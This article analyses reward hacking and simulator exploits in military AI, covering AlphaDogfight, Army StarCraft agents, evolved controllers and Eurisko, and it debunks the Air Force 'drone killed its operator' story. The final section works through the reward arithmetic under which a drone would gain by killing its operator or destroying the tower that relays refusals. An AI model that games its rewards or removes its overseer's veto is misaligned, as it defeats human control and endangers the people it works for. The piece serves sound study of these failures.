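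Their reward did include a penalty for sitting in the enemy's line of fire. The penalty covered a wider cone and a longer range than the bonus for shooting, so a shooter would have lost more reward than it gained in a pass where both sides aimed perfectly. The shooter gained reward overall when it held its aim and the enemy's aim wavered, which happened often against opponents that aimed less well.

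The same formulas suggest why Lockheed's policy gave up its attacks at 800 ft. Its bonus for shooting faded out around 1,000 ft and had fallen to about 2% of its full value by 800 ft, although shots in the simulator did the most damage at closer range. The penalty for being shot at still applied down to about 400 ft. Between 800 and 500 ft, a Lockheed aircraft that continued its attack could therefore gain almost no bonus and risked a substantial penalty.

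Pope and colleagues suspect a different cause. For some of the training, they had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten so that each fight would include more shooting to learn from. No single pass could then decide a fight, so a good position for the next pass was worth more than a few extra shots. In the contest, there was usually no next pass. They also hadn't included the opponent's remaining health in the policy's inputs, so it sometimes let a nearly beaten enemy go. Whichever cause mattered more, Lockheed lost the final partly because it had trained in a slightly different version of the simulator from the one used in the contest.

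DeMay and colleagues had warned of this kind of trouble, writing that rewards engineers add to speed up learning tend to encourage behaviour that nobody intended. Lockheed's shooters weren't a clear case of reward misspecification, though, because the contest scored hits from the front and from behind equally, and any policy that learned this scoring faithfully would have treated them the same way. In real combat, direction matters a great deal, since a head-on attacker faces the enemy's gun and may collide with the enemy's aircraft.

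### When a rounding error decides a fight

Lockheed's engineers also found that when they gave identical inputs to identical neural networks on two kinds of graphics processor, the outputs differed by around 0.000001. This difference was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss, or a loss into a win. Pope and colleagues think the chips round numbers differently, though they did not confirm it.

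Such a small difference can matter because each output affects everything after it. A slightly different stick movement puts the aircraft in a slightly different place, which changes the policy's next observation, and this repeats 50 times a second. If the difference doubled every second, it would grow a millionfold in 20 seconds. The scoring also has a sharp cutoff, so an aircraft 0.99 degrees off target does full damage and one 1.01 degrees off does none.

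To fix this, Lockheed cut the observations to six decimal places and the commands to two, then retrained. Coarser commands did not make the policies worse. Lockheed tested each version in 300 fights against three opponents and scored it by wins minus losses. The last version without any cutting scored 111. Two versions with cutting throughout scored 116 and 134, and Lockheed entered the better one. The versions also differed in training time, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the cutting.

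The difference came from the chips that ran the policy and was about as likely to help one side as the other, so it wasn't an exploit. But it shows that the result of a single fight is weak evidence, and that policies this sensitive need a margin for error before they control a real aircraft, whose sensors and controls are off by far more than a millionth.

### What Banger was up against

Banger fought from a chair, wearing a virtual reality headset. Ben Bell, Heron's senior machine-learning engineer, acknowledged in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that this put the pilot at a disadvantage, because a headset is a poor substitute for looking around a real sky and the policy had instant information about its surroundings.

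APL tried to make up for this. DeMay and colleagues write that they designed Banger's display, with help from current and former pilots, to match the information the policy received. It showed the enemy's distance, relative altitude and closing speed, along with both aircraft's health. An icon pointed towards the enemy when Banger couldn't see it, and a red overlay flashed when the enemy was hitting him. He therefore had some of the same idealized sensor information, but he had to read it off a screen and react, while the policy could turn it into a new command 50 times a second.

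The simulator also spared Banger the physical strain of flying, which probably made the fifth and last fight easier for him than it would have been in a real cockpit. Both aircraft circled for a long time at 9 g in that fight. A real pilot at 9 g must tense their legs and abdomen and control their breathing to stay conscious. The squadron commander in The War Zone recalled holding 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge and then going home for a nap. Heron's policy stayed within the F-16's limits, as Air & Space Forces Magazine noted, so it did not win by turning harder than the real aircraft could.

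Banger's habits may have hurt him more than the headset did. Training rules, which keep pilots safe in practice fights, forbid F-16 pilots to pass within 500 ft of each other. The Navy commander explains that his service prohibits head-on gun attacks in training because pilots who point at each other may collide. Pilots therefore don't practise making these attacks or defending against them. Banger followed the rules at first, then began to adapt. "Standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working," he said between rounds. He survived longer each time. In the fifth fight, he turned hard away from the merge, the moment when the two aircraft pass, and prolonged the fight, but Falco eventually got behind him and won.

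### Was the head-on attack an exploit?

Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, said the policy could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", The Next Web reported the day after the final. He said he had noticed some peculiar behaviour in the fights but didn't name an artifact. The most likely candidates are exact information and the absence of collisions.

DeMay and colleagues conclude that the best teams could beat expert pilots, "albeit with some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". Darcey said that Heron had known about this advantage all along. Pope and colleagues listed imperfect information among the things they still had to add before their policy could fly. Perfect information would help a policy keep its target inside the cone, whose edge is 52 ft from its centre at 3,000 ft and 17 ft at 1,000 ft. A policy that misjudged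 the enemy's position by that much would keep losing its target during a pass that lasts less than two seconds. But an oncoming aircraft stays in nearly the same direction, so a short delay in the data would spoil a head-on shot less than a shot in a turning fight.

The collision risk probably changes the value of the tactic more. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's policy sometimes came within 100 ft of its opponent. If two real aircraft are on an exact collision course at 800 knots and only one turns away, at 9 g, the distance at which it must start turning depends on how much room the pilot wants. The attack ends when the turn begins.

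| Separation wanted when they pass | Turn must begin at | Share of the pass's damage done by then |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (as in the simulator) | No turn needed | 100% |
| 100 ft | 1,120 ft | 56% |
| 500 ft (the training rule) | 2,510 ft | 4% |

The calculation is rough. It lets the aircraft reach 9 g instantly, which favours the attacker, and it assumes that the enemy doesn't also turn away, which would help both aircraft avoid a collision. Still, it shows how much the scoring favoured a policy that did not have to turn. The scoring rewarded the last few hundred feet most, when a real pilot is running out of time to avoid a crash. An aircraft that kept shooting until 500 ft would have 0.37 seconds left, enough to move about 20 ft off its path.

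A defender of the tactic could argue that the Air Force keeps its pilots 500 ft apart to prevent deaths in training, and that an enemy would not observe this limit. On this view, Banger's unfamiliarity with head-on attacks was a real weakness, and a policy that exploited it was not relying on the simulator. Bell similarly argued that a tactic that frightens human pilots may still work, and that trust should come from carrying out a mission with a high rate of success.

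That defence addresses only part of the objection. The Center for Public Integrity pointed out that the 500 ft limit also has a use in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and suck metal into the engine. In the simulator, a kill ended the fight at once and left no wreckage. In reality, rounds the loser had already fired would also keep flying. Heron often won the final's exchanges with little health left, and several of those wins might have killed both pilots in real combat.

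Bell said the policy gave equal weight to damaging the enemy and protecting itself, and that it would take a 51% chance of a kill as the aircraft approached each other. A pilot who took five such chances, and died if any failed, would survive all five about 3% of the time. Heron's policy usually did much better than 51%, with 213 kills to 16 losses against other teams' software, but few air forces would accept for a crewed fighter its rule for deciding whether to attack. This is reward misspecification, and it would remain in a perfect simulator. Bell said that Heron could make the policy more careful, but an air force might not want that for a cheap drone that it could trade for an enemy fighter.

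The rest of Falco's flying looks less suspect. Darcey said that when Lockheed's policy and Banger avoided the head-on pass, Falco got behind them with conventional manoeuvres and shot from there. It did this in the fifth fight with Banger, for example. This skill depended on the flight dynamics model, which Pope and colleagues describe as unusually accurate for research of this kind. The F-16's real limits also applied throughout. But Falco still relied on the same wide cone and exact data for the shots that ended those fights.

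The win over Lockheed in the final is harder to defend. Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed's policy, report that whenever it survived the opening head-on attack, it could usually gain the better position and keep it. They had an interest in saying so, but if they are right, the head-on attack decided the championship, and a different team might have won in a simulator with a realistic gun and a penalty for collisions.

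The head-on attack was therefore probably in part an exploit. Surprise and precise aim would still help an attacker in a real fight, but the simulator removed most of the danger and gave extra reward for the most dangerous part. How much of the advantage would remain can only be estimated by calculation, because neither Pope and colleagues nor DeMay and colleagues report any fights with noisy data, real bullets or a collision rule. Rerunning the fights with those changes would test this directly.

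DARPA's description of the result became more confident with time. The day after the final, Javorsek wondered about simulator artifacts. Seven months later, his conference slides, *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (Javorsek, 2021), listed as "not debatable" the claim that pilots without AI assistance will lose to opponents who have it. The contest supports a much narrower claim, that a learned policy can beat an expert in a one-on-one gun fight when it knows the expert's exact position.

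## Which other exploits have been documented in military simulations?

Few cases are as well documented as the AlphaDogfight Trials. Most are recorded only in a paragraph or a sentence from someone who was there. Several of the best-known cases come from games, and some turn out not to be exploits.

### Physics shortcuts

In early experiments with the US Army Research Laboratory's artificial commander, Goecks and colleagues found that the agent had exploited "a simulator deficiency allowing armored assets to cross impassable terrain". The agent's force had to cross a wadi, or dry riverbed, that is impassable except at a few crossing points, so a human commander would have to plan the attack around them.

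The rewards favoured exploiting such a flaw. In the StarCraft II version of the mission, the published reward for crossing the wadi is the same at a proper crossing point as anywhere else. In OpSim, the planning simulator, the commander lost 0.01 points at every step for each kilometre a unit still had to travel to the goal, so any short cut reduced the penalty. Ten steps with a unit 10 km away lost the commander one point, as much as when the enemy destroyed a friendly unit.

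Goecks and colleagues don't specify which of the two simulators had the flaw, what it was or how they fixed it. The flaw may have been in the StarCraft version, because the team drew that map with the game's terrain editor and copied the real ground only loosely. They noticed the behaviour when they studied the agent after training.

A similar exploit appeared in NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train simulated robots. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes it in a collection of stories from researchers who use simulated evolution, which keeps the best-scoring programs, varies them at random and repeats. Players put up walls so that the robots would learn to walk around them. Instead, the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the commercial game engine and carried them straight up the walls. Once the developers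 fixed the bug, the robots went around.

An older case in the same collection dates from the 1990s, when Robert Feldt, a computer scientist at Chalmers University in Sweden, evolved programs to control an aircraft-arresting system. A hook on the landing aircraft catches a cable, which pulls tape off two drums, and a computer sets how hard the drums are braked. The task, taken from a US Air Force specification, was to stop the aircraft within 335 m without subjecting the pilot to more than 2.8 g, overloading the cable or putting more force on the hook than the airframe could bear. An aircraft that arrives at 100 m/s needs an average of about 1.5 g to stop in that distance, so a program had limited room for error.

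Feldt expected evolution to need many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, it produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The programs had learned to brake so violently that the calculated force on the hook became too large for the computer to store and came out as zero. The simulator therefore scored the stop as perfectly gentle, though it would have wrecked the aircraft.

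Feldt co-wrote the collection, so the story is first-hand, but he told it some twenty years later and it doesn't quite match what he wrote at the time. The collection puts the system on an aircraft carrier, whereas Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, describes one on a runway and doesn't mention an overflow. The programs in that paper weren't nearly perfect either, as the best of the 80 failed 392 of 10,000 test landings and the worst failed 3,609.

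In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999), Feldt analysed 400 programs he had evolved with the same simulator. Their failures make physical sense. The programs tended to brake light, fast aircraft too hard and to run out of room with heavy, fast ones. This suggests that Feldt had already repaired the overflow, and that the exploit appeared in trial runs he never published.

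The mechanism is also unclear. Feldt had the simulator converted from the programming language C to Java, and his evolved programs could use floating-point numbers, the usual format for fractions. In Java, a floating-point number that grows too large becomes "infinity", not zero. The fault was probably in a whole-number calculation, since whole numbers do wrap around when they grow too large, or in an earlier version of the simulator.

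In 1998, Feldt warned that the simulator must be free from errors because it evaluates every program, which makes it a single point of failure. His own simulator still had known simplifications, omitting the inertia of the hydraulic brakes and the bouncing caused by stretch in the tape. At 100 m/s, a program set a new brake pressure ten times a second, and the simulated brakes responded instantly. A program could have exploited this too, though Feldt reports no such case.

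Learned or evolved behavior can also exploit numerical errors less dramatic than an overflow. Simulators usually advance time in small steps and simplify motion within each one. In the 1990s, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim in such a simulator. Its errors were small for ordinary movement but built up during very fast movement, so some creatures learned to twitch small body parts rapidly and swim at high speed using energy that the errors created. Feldt's simulator used steps of 62.5 milliseconds, during which an aircraft landing at 100 m/s travels more than 6 m.

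### Sensor idealizations

The AlphaDogfight winner probably benefited from having the enemy's exact position. Clear accounts of other military policies that won by using information they would not have in real combat are hard to find, although the conditions for such exploits are common.

One likely reason is that these exploits don't look odd. A tank driving through a cliff is obviously wrong on a replay, but a reviewer who can see both sides may not notice that a policy is turning towards an enemy it shouldn't be able to see, because the move looks like good judgement. The only way to be sure is to remove the policy's access to the enemy's hidden position and see whether it still wins.

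The Army's two simulators gave agents different information about the enemy. In OpSim, the agent knew only about enemies that its own units' sensors could detect. In the StarCraft version, Goecks and colleagues turned on the "fog of war", which hides distant enemies, for some experiments and turned it off for others. The game's strongest built-in opponents also cheat by using information hidden from players. An agent trained against an opponent that always knows the agent's location has little reason to learn concealment, so giving one side unrealistically complete information can distort the other side's tactics.

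The best-documented example is still the simulated Doom game, in which an agent learned to make fireballs vanish. The original researchers, quoted in Dharna and colleagues' collection, explain that the agent could do this because it observed the hidden internal state of the neural network that served as its simulator. A player of the real game sees only the screen, but this agent could in effect read the game engine's memory and look for movements that disturbed it.

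### Engagement-rule gaps

Another often-told StarCraft II case comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a civilian research benchmark rather than the Army's version of the game. It tests whether agents can learn to cooperate in a fight between two small armies, with a separate learning agent controlling each unit on one side. Jakob Foerster, who helped build the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that the team first rewarded agents without any bonuses for intermediate progress. Rewards went up, and the team assumed that the agents were learning to fight.

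When the researchers looked at the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the benchmark controlled them. Once a unit left that area, StarCraft's built-in AI, a fairly good player, took over. The agents did better this way than by fighting the battles themselves, and the benchmark counted the wins as theirs. The team changed the rules at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

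The benchmark is a game, but military simulators also use units that follow scripts when nobody is directing them. The Army's version of StarCraft happens to close this loophole. Goecks and colleagues changed the agent's units to neither attack nor defend themselves without its orders, so an agent that abandoned them would have lost them.

Dharna and colleagues also point out that the label for an exploit depends partly on the fix. They count this case as a weakness in the environment, but would have called it reward hacking if the team had left the boundary unchanged and penalized the agents for crossing it.

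Scoring rules can also miscount losses. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved player of the Atari game Q\*bert that lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The player earned points for the kill, but a bug kept the game from counting the player's own death, so it could repeat this until time ran out. If a military simulator counted enemy losses correctly but missed some friendly losses, a policy trained in it would learn to make the same kind of trade.

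Simulations of air combat beyond visual range have many rules that a policy could exploit. *BVR Gym* (2024), an open simulator for training such policies, launches missiles automatically once the launch conditions are met, and both aircraft start every fight from the same positions. The simulator automates the launch because a missile shot takes two to four minutes of simulated time to play out, and an agent that fires at random wastes nearly all of its missiles.

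No exploit has been reported in *BVR Gym*, but its agent could have learned the timing of its opponent's shots instead of how to defeat a missile. During training, the agent became good at dodging the enemy's first missile, and the enemy began to use its second one more often. This may be real skill at evasion, but an opponent that always starts in the same place and fires by a fixed rule is easy to predict. Tests with varied starting positions and a less predictable opponent would show which the agent learned.

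The oldest famous case is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University to discover new rules of thumb by modifying old ones. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a championship of Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction wargame that resembles naval warfare and is played on paper with dice. Each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on warships. Most entrants bought around 20 ships, but Eurisko won the championship with 96, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

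The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and Eurisko won again. One of its tricks that year was to sink its own damaged ships, because they lowered the agility of the whole fleet. Most of what people know about Eurisko comes from Lenat. In a 1983 article in *Artificial Intelligence*, he gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, since he had steered and pruned its searches. The story is therefore weaker evidence of what a machine will find on its own than many retellings suggest.

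Eurisko's tournament wins were legitimate because its fleet only had to fight under the tournament's rules, just as AlphaGo only had to play under the rules of Go. The fleet would become an exploit only if a navy used it to design real ships, because damaged ships in a real fleet do not automatically slow down the healthy ones. Goecks and colleagues cite a comparison of ten games with ten military command tasks, which found the two very different, mainly because games have fixed rules that AI agents regularly exploit.

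### Cases where the reward is at fault

Goecks and colleagues warn that learned commanders will sacrifice their own units, a problem that would remain in a perfect simulator. Their published rewards show how this happens. In StarCraft, the penalty for losing a unit equaled the reward for destroying an enemy one, so trading one for one didn't lower the commander's score. The reward for crossing the wadi offset the loss of one more unit. In OpSim, too, the two sides' units had equal and opposite values.

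Under these numbers, sacrificing units is acceptable but not inevitable. In OpSim, the trained commander lost an average of 0.4 units per battle, against about 4 for a commander that followed rules written by military experts, and it destroyed more of the enemy. It sent only its most lethal units into the fight and kept the vulnerable ones away. The danger is in missions where the highest-scoring plan involves heavy losses.

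*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a more recent Army project that ran into a different reward problem. The project, a prototype from the Army Cyber Institute, is meant to help small-unit leaders plan an attack in a few hours on an ordinary gaming computer. In one test, a learned policy controlled a squad of about ten soldiers who had to destroy an enemy squad in a simulated village. Corbett trained five versions of the policy for less than four hours each, and in four of them the squad killed nobody.

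| Version | Average reward | Enemies killed per episode | Own soldiers lost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter planning horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No reward for individual kills and losses | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

The three highest scores came from squads that did no fighting. Corbett attributes this to training that settled early on a mediocre plan and stopped exploring alternatives. However, the published rewards suggest that the plan may have been a good way to earn points. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points plus 0.45 for each soldier, or about 9.5 in all. Each decision that moved the squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002, and an episode lasted up to 5,000 steps. If the squad made one decision per step, it could earn up to 10 points just by approaching.

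The squad didn't have to keep getting closer, because a decision that took it farther away reduced its score by only 0.0008. A squad that stepped forward and back for a whole episode would finish with 3 points, while fighting risked a loss of about 10 points if the enemy destroyed the squad.

With no kills, the bonus for approaching is the only item in the published list that adds points. Either that bonus produced nearly all of the reward, which would make this reward misspecification, or the simulator was awarding points for something not on the list. Corbett doesn't describe how the squads behaved in these runs, but replays would show whether they were creeping towards the enemy, pacing or standing still.

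If the squads had learned to fight, they might well have found an exploit. Corbett notes that soldiers in this simulator, RIDE, can't enter or take cover in buildings, call for artillery or send scouts ahead. A policy that learned to win in villages where nobody can hide indoors would have learned very little about fighting in real ones.

The think tank RAND also had trouble with rewards in AFSIM, a standard US military combat simulator. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained agents on simplified missions against surface-to-air missile sites. The agents learned to coordinate, with strike aircraft taking advantage of jammers and decoys. The team warned that rewards can drastically change agents' behavior, often unexpectedly, and that designers must take care that rewards capture risk and intent.

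RAND's work also helps explain why exploits in this field would be hard to recognise. Zhang and colleagues point out that air forces have flown very few real missions against air defences, compared with the amount of data machine learning normally uses, and that nearly all of them succeeded. Engineers therefore have almost no records of failed missions to compare with a simulated aircraft that survives a missile site by some odd manoeuvre.

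### How complete is the record?

The four cases most often described as exploits in military or war-game settings all come from participants' accounts, none of which includes a measurement of how much the artifact helped.

| Case | Who tells it | Is it an exploit? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armour on impassable terrain | The team that trained the agent | Yes | Not described |
| StarCraft units that left the fight | A member of the team | Yes, in a game | Changed the boundary rules |
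| Aircraft-arresting system | Its developer, about 20 years later | Yes | Not described |
| Eurisko's fleets | Its developer | Only if applied to real warships | Organisers changed the tournament rules |

First-hand accounts are valuable because only the people involved know what they expected and what they saw. But people misremember details, as with the carrier that was really a runway, even in a collection that Lehman and colleagues describe as fact-checked. The tellers are also usually the people who built the faulty simulator, and they alone decide how much to reveal.

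The two large collections can't show how common exploits are. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26 stories, 16 of them new accounts from the researchers involved. Neither project counted the training runs where nothing strange happened, and both favoured surprising stories. An exploit that only raised a win rate from 60% to 70% would make a poor story, though it might matter more to someone buying a weapon.

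Most exploits are probably never published. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers tend to see them as obstacles, so they fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the corrected result. Feldt's papers seem to follow this pattern, and the Army's tank story gets one sentence in a paper on another subject.

Many other exploits may go unnoticed. Goecks and colleagues describe a learned air-defence commander that outperformed human experts in a simulator built on a commercial game engine, against attackers that followed fixed or random routes. That result could reflect skill, an exploit or both. Results from missile-evasion and naval simulators are hard to interpret for the same reason.

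Other exploits remain secret, because a useful account of one also describes a flaw in a simulator that an armed force relies on, and may reveal what that force believes about an enemy's weapons. Companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet as well. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether classified programmes have found few exploits or many. The most detailed military simulators may contain fewer crude errors than a modified video game, but they have far more rules and models that could contain errors.

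Even the published military cases don't include a test of how much the exploit contributed to the policy's performance. The test is to remove the artifact and run the same policy again, as Kadian and colleagues did when they stopped their wheeled robot from sliding along walls. For the Army's tanks, this would mean making the wadi truly impassable and seeing how often the same commander still won.

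## Did an Air Force drone kill its operator in a simulation?

An Air Force drone almost certainly did not kill its operator in a simulation. The officer who told the story, the most famous one about a military AI in a simulator, said afterwards that the Air Force had never run the simulation. The story therefore has weaker support than the Army's wadi-crossing tanks or Feldt's aircraft brakes. A reward could still favour the behaviour he described, but simple arithmetic shows that it would do so only under narrow conditions.

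### How the story spread

Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton was the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He had worked on Auto-GCAS, a system that takes control of an F-16 to stop it hitting the ground, and he commanded the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a centre for testing autonomous drones. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit on future air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023, he warned that AI is easy to trick and finds unexpected ways to reach its goals.

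On 26 May the society published *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, by its magazine's editors, Robinson and Bridgewater. The section on Hamilton had a heading that asked whether Skynet, the murderous military AI of the *Terminator* films, had already arrived. In their account, Hamilton described a simulated drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision. The drone earned points for each site. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator, who was "keeping it from accomplishing its objective". The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton presented this as something his side had done, saying, "We were training it in simulation."

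According to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI…*, few people noticed the story until 31 May, when social media accounts began to post screenshots. Many posts left out that the killing had supposedly happened in a simulation. The timing helped the story spread. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) noted that industry leaders had just signed a letter warning that AI posed a "risk of extinction".

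The story reached the news sites on Thursday 1 June. The first version of Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* had no quotation marks around "Kills". Insider and Fox News ran similar headlines. Channel 4's fact check *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, ‘Kills’ Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, which reuses Vice's headline, found that the Vice article had drawn tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours.

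Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, told Insider that the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" and that Hamilton's comments appeared to have been "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal". Vice recorded that it put quotation marks around "Kills" at 8:37 p.m. on 1 June, added the Air Force's denial at 12:55 a.m. on 2 June, and changed the story again at 7:30 a.m. because the society had sent it a statement from Hamilton.

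In that statement, which the society also added to its write-up on 2 June, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". He said he had described a "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that the Air Force wouldn't need to run it to see that this was "a plausible outcome".

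### What remains unknown

Nobody has publicly identified the thought experiment. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), a British fact-check, reported having no details of the experiment or its origin outside the military. It could have come from a university, a defence contractor, a conference conversation or a blog post and still fit Hamilton's description.

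The official explanations also aren't very consistent. An anecdote normally describes something that happened, which a thought experiment does not. "Taken out of context" implies that the full talk would have made the meaning clear, but Hamilton said he had misspoken. By 2 June, Stefanek had dropped the ambiguity and called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023).

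The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator…* doubted that a press office in the Pentagon would necessarily know about an obscure test at Eglin, which might have taken place entirely on computers. That is a fair objection to Stefanek's denial, but not to Hamilton's, because he commanded a group at Eglin. Hamilton had an obvious reason to end the controversy, but he was also the only known source for the simulation, and no document, engineer or second witness has ever supported his first account. Channel 4 sensibly concluded that there was no evidence the simulation took place and strong evidence that it did not.

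Reporters who tried to find out more learned little. Defense News asked to speak to Hamilton, but he was unavailable. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga…* (2023), published two weeks later, reports that the Air Force answered an interview request with one sentence promising to look for opportunities to share information about AI.

### Ten missile sites and three refusals

Hamilton's story is detailed enough for a small model. Suppose a simulated mission contains ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator refuses permission for three of them. The drone has plenty of missiles and fires at every site it finds unless the operator says no.

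If the drone obeys, it destroys seven sites and earns 70 points. If it kills the operator first, nobody refuses its strikes, so it destroys all ten sites and earns 100. The engineers then subtract 50 points for killing the operator, so that plan earns 50, less than obeying. But destroying the communication tower also stops the refusals, and the engineers have set no penalty for it, so the drone can still earn 100.

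| What the drone does | Fires unless told no | Same, with 50 points off for killing the operator | Fires only after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator first | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower first | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In the last column, the only change is that the drone must receive a yes before each shot, so a dead operator or a broken link leaves it with no targets. Even if it collected all seven approvals before attacking the operator, it would still have only 70 points, so killing the operator gains nothing, whatever the penalty.

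Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that the human gave the final "go/no go", and Hamilton described an operator who sometimes said yes and sometimes said no. None of them said what the drone did when it received no answer. Whether the story makes sense depends on that detail, and someone who had run the simulation would probably have known it.

The 50-point penalty also fails to deter the drone whenever the refused sites are worth more than 50 points. It works when the operator refuses three sites, but when the operator refuses six, the drone earns 40 points by obeying and 50 by killing the operator. A penalty that worked in training could therefore fail on a mission with a more cautious operator.

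### What else the simulator would need

For a simulated drone to kill its operator, the simulator has to represent the operator as something a missile can hit. In many simulators, the operator would be only a yes-or-no signal with no location. The engineers would have to give the operator a position and add a rule that the refusals stop when the operator dies. For the second half of the story, in which the drone attacks the communications tower, they would also have to build the tower and route the refusals through it. These are deliberate additions that a team would not need if it only wanted to teach a drone to find missile sites.

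If the drone could ignore a refusal without penalty, it would fire at all ten sites, earn 100 points, and gain nothing by attacking the operator. The story therefore requires that a refusal either block the shot or make the drone lose points, while nothing prevents the drone from shooting its operator. The reward must also not penalize destroying a site that the operator would have refused if still alive. The War Zone asked why engineers would make the drone lose points for attacking its own side when they could block such attacks completely, for example by forbidding it to fire inside certain areas.

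It also needs plenty of ammunition. Suppose the drone carries four missiles. If it obeys, it fires all four at approved sites and earns 40 points. If it fires one at the operator, it has three left and earns 30. Refusals lower the drone's score only when it would run out of approved targets before it runs out of missiles, and a small drone sent against many sites will often run out of missiles first.

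Finally, training has to come across the attack by trial and error. Suppose the policy picks from a list of twelve things to shoot at: the ten sites, the operator and the tower. A policy that acts at random would hit the operator within the first few dozen shots, and training would soon reinforce whatever raised the score. Now suppose instead the operator is far behind the drone's starting point, and reaching them takes 20 correct choices of direction in a row, with five options each time. A random policy would get there about once in 95 trillion tries, so training would almost certainly never find the attack without some reward along the way.

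The drone would probably learn an easier way to earn the points first. If the operator needs three seconds to refuse and the drone can fire in one, a drone that shoots immediately earns 100 points and has no need to attack its own side. A random policy will sometimes fire early by accident, so firing early is much easier to learn than flying back to base to attack.

### A wrong reward or a wrong simulator?

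The drone in the ten-site example misbehaves mostly because of its reward. The designers wanted it to destroy only the sites that the operator approved, but they rewarded it for destroying any site. A more accurate simulator would not fix this error, which is called reward misspecification. Taking off points for killing the operator blocks only one of the ways the drone can earn reward for unapproved sites.

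The diagnosis is easy to check with a different reward. Suppose the reward subtracts 20 points for each destroyed site that the operator refused or would have refused, and those three sites are already marked in the simulator. Removing the operator then earns 70 − 60 = 10 points, while obeying earns 70. Destroying the tower also earns 10, although the new rule doesn't mention towers.

Any gap between the simulated and real engagement rules would be in the rule that silence from the operator means permission to fire. Military drones are commonly programmed to circle or fly home when they lose contact with their operators. If the real drone would do that but the simulated one keeps shooting, the simulator has the rule wrong, and attacking the operator would be an exploit because it would give no advantage once the simulated drone followed the real rule. If the real drone would keep shooting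 without contact, the simulator is accurate, and the attack would work on a real battlefield too. An operator within the drone's reach could be another artifact, since the crews of large American drones often sit thousands of miles from the aircraft.

### Is the outcome plausible?

Hamilton's claim that nobody needs to run the experiment is partly right. Given the first column of the table, a policy that maximises reward will attack the operator or the tower, and a simulation would only confirm the arithmetic. Designers do write rewards with this flaw. For example, the Army's StarCraft rewards deducted only 10 points for losing a friendly unit. If a designer scored the operator as a friendly unit, killing the operator would earn 90 points, compared with 70 for obeying.

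The objection to Hamilton's story is that a team would have to make a series of odd choices at once. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he didn't think it could have happened as described, and that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons, under Directive 3000.09, would have caught anything like it. A review before fielding is reassuring about weapons in service, but it doesn't prevent strange behaviour in an early simulation, which is where Hamilton's story was set.

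Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of the West of England, gave a more practical reason for doubt in the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*. He said aircraft designers always include a second computer, programmed in the old-fashioned way, which "can pull the plug" when the first does something strange. Such a computer could easily forbid shots at the operator. It would protect the tower only if its programmers had anticipated an attack there, so the part of Hamilton's story in which the drone attacks the tower is harder to rule out.

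Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about military AI, accepted that reinforcement learning often produces surprises, but objected to the idea of a machine that understands its situation and turns on its controller. He told DefenseScoop that surprising agents usually follow their instructions too literally or find a hack in the reward. His favourite example was a program that paused Tetris just before it lost. This is a good objection to Hamilton's wording, that the system "started realising" what the operator was doing, but it doesn't rule out the behaviour. A policy can learn to attack the operator without knowing what an operator is, if it earned more points in episodes where the operator was blown up.

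Vice compared the drone to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about an extremely powerful AI that has orders to make paperclips and removes anyone in its way. The drone would need only a weapon and a badly designed reward, not extreme power. A closer match is the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed in 2016. In the game, a machine can either act at once or let a human decide whether to stop it. A machine that is certain that acting is worthwhile gains nothing by letting the human decide, but one that is uncertain does better to let the human decide if the human judges well.

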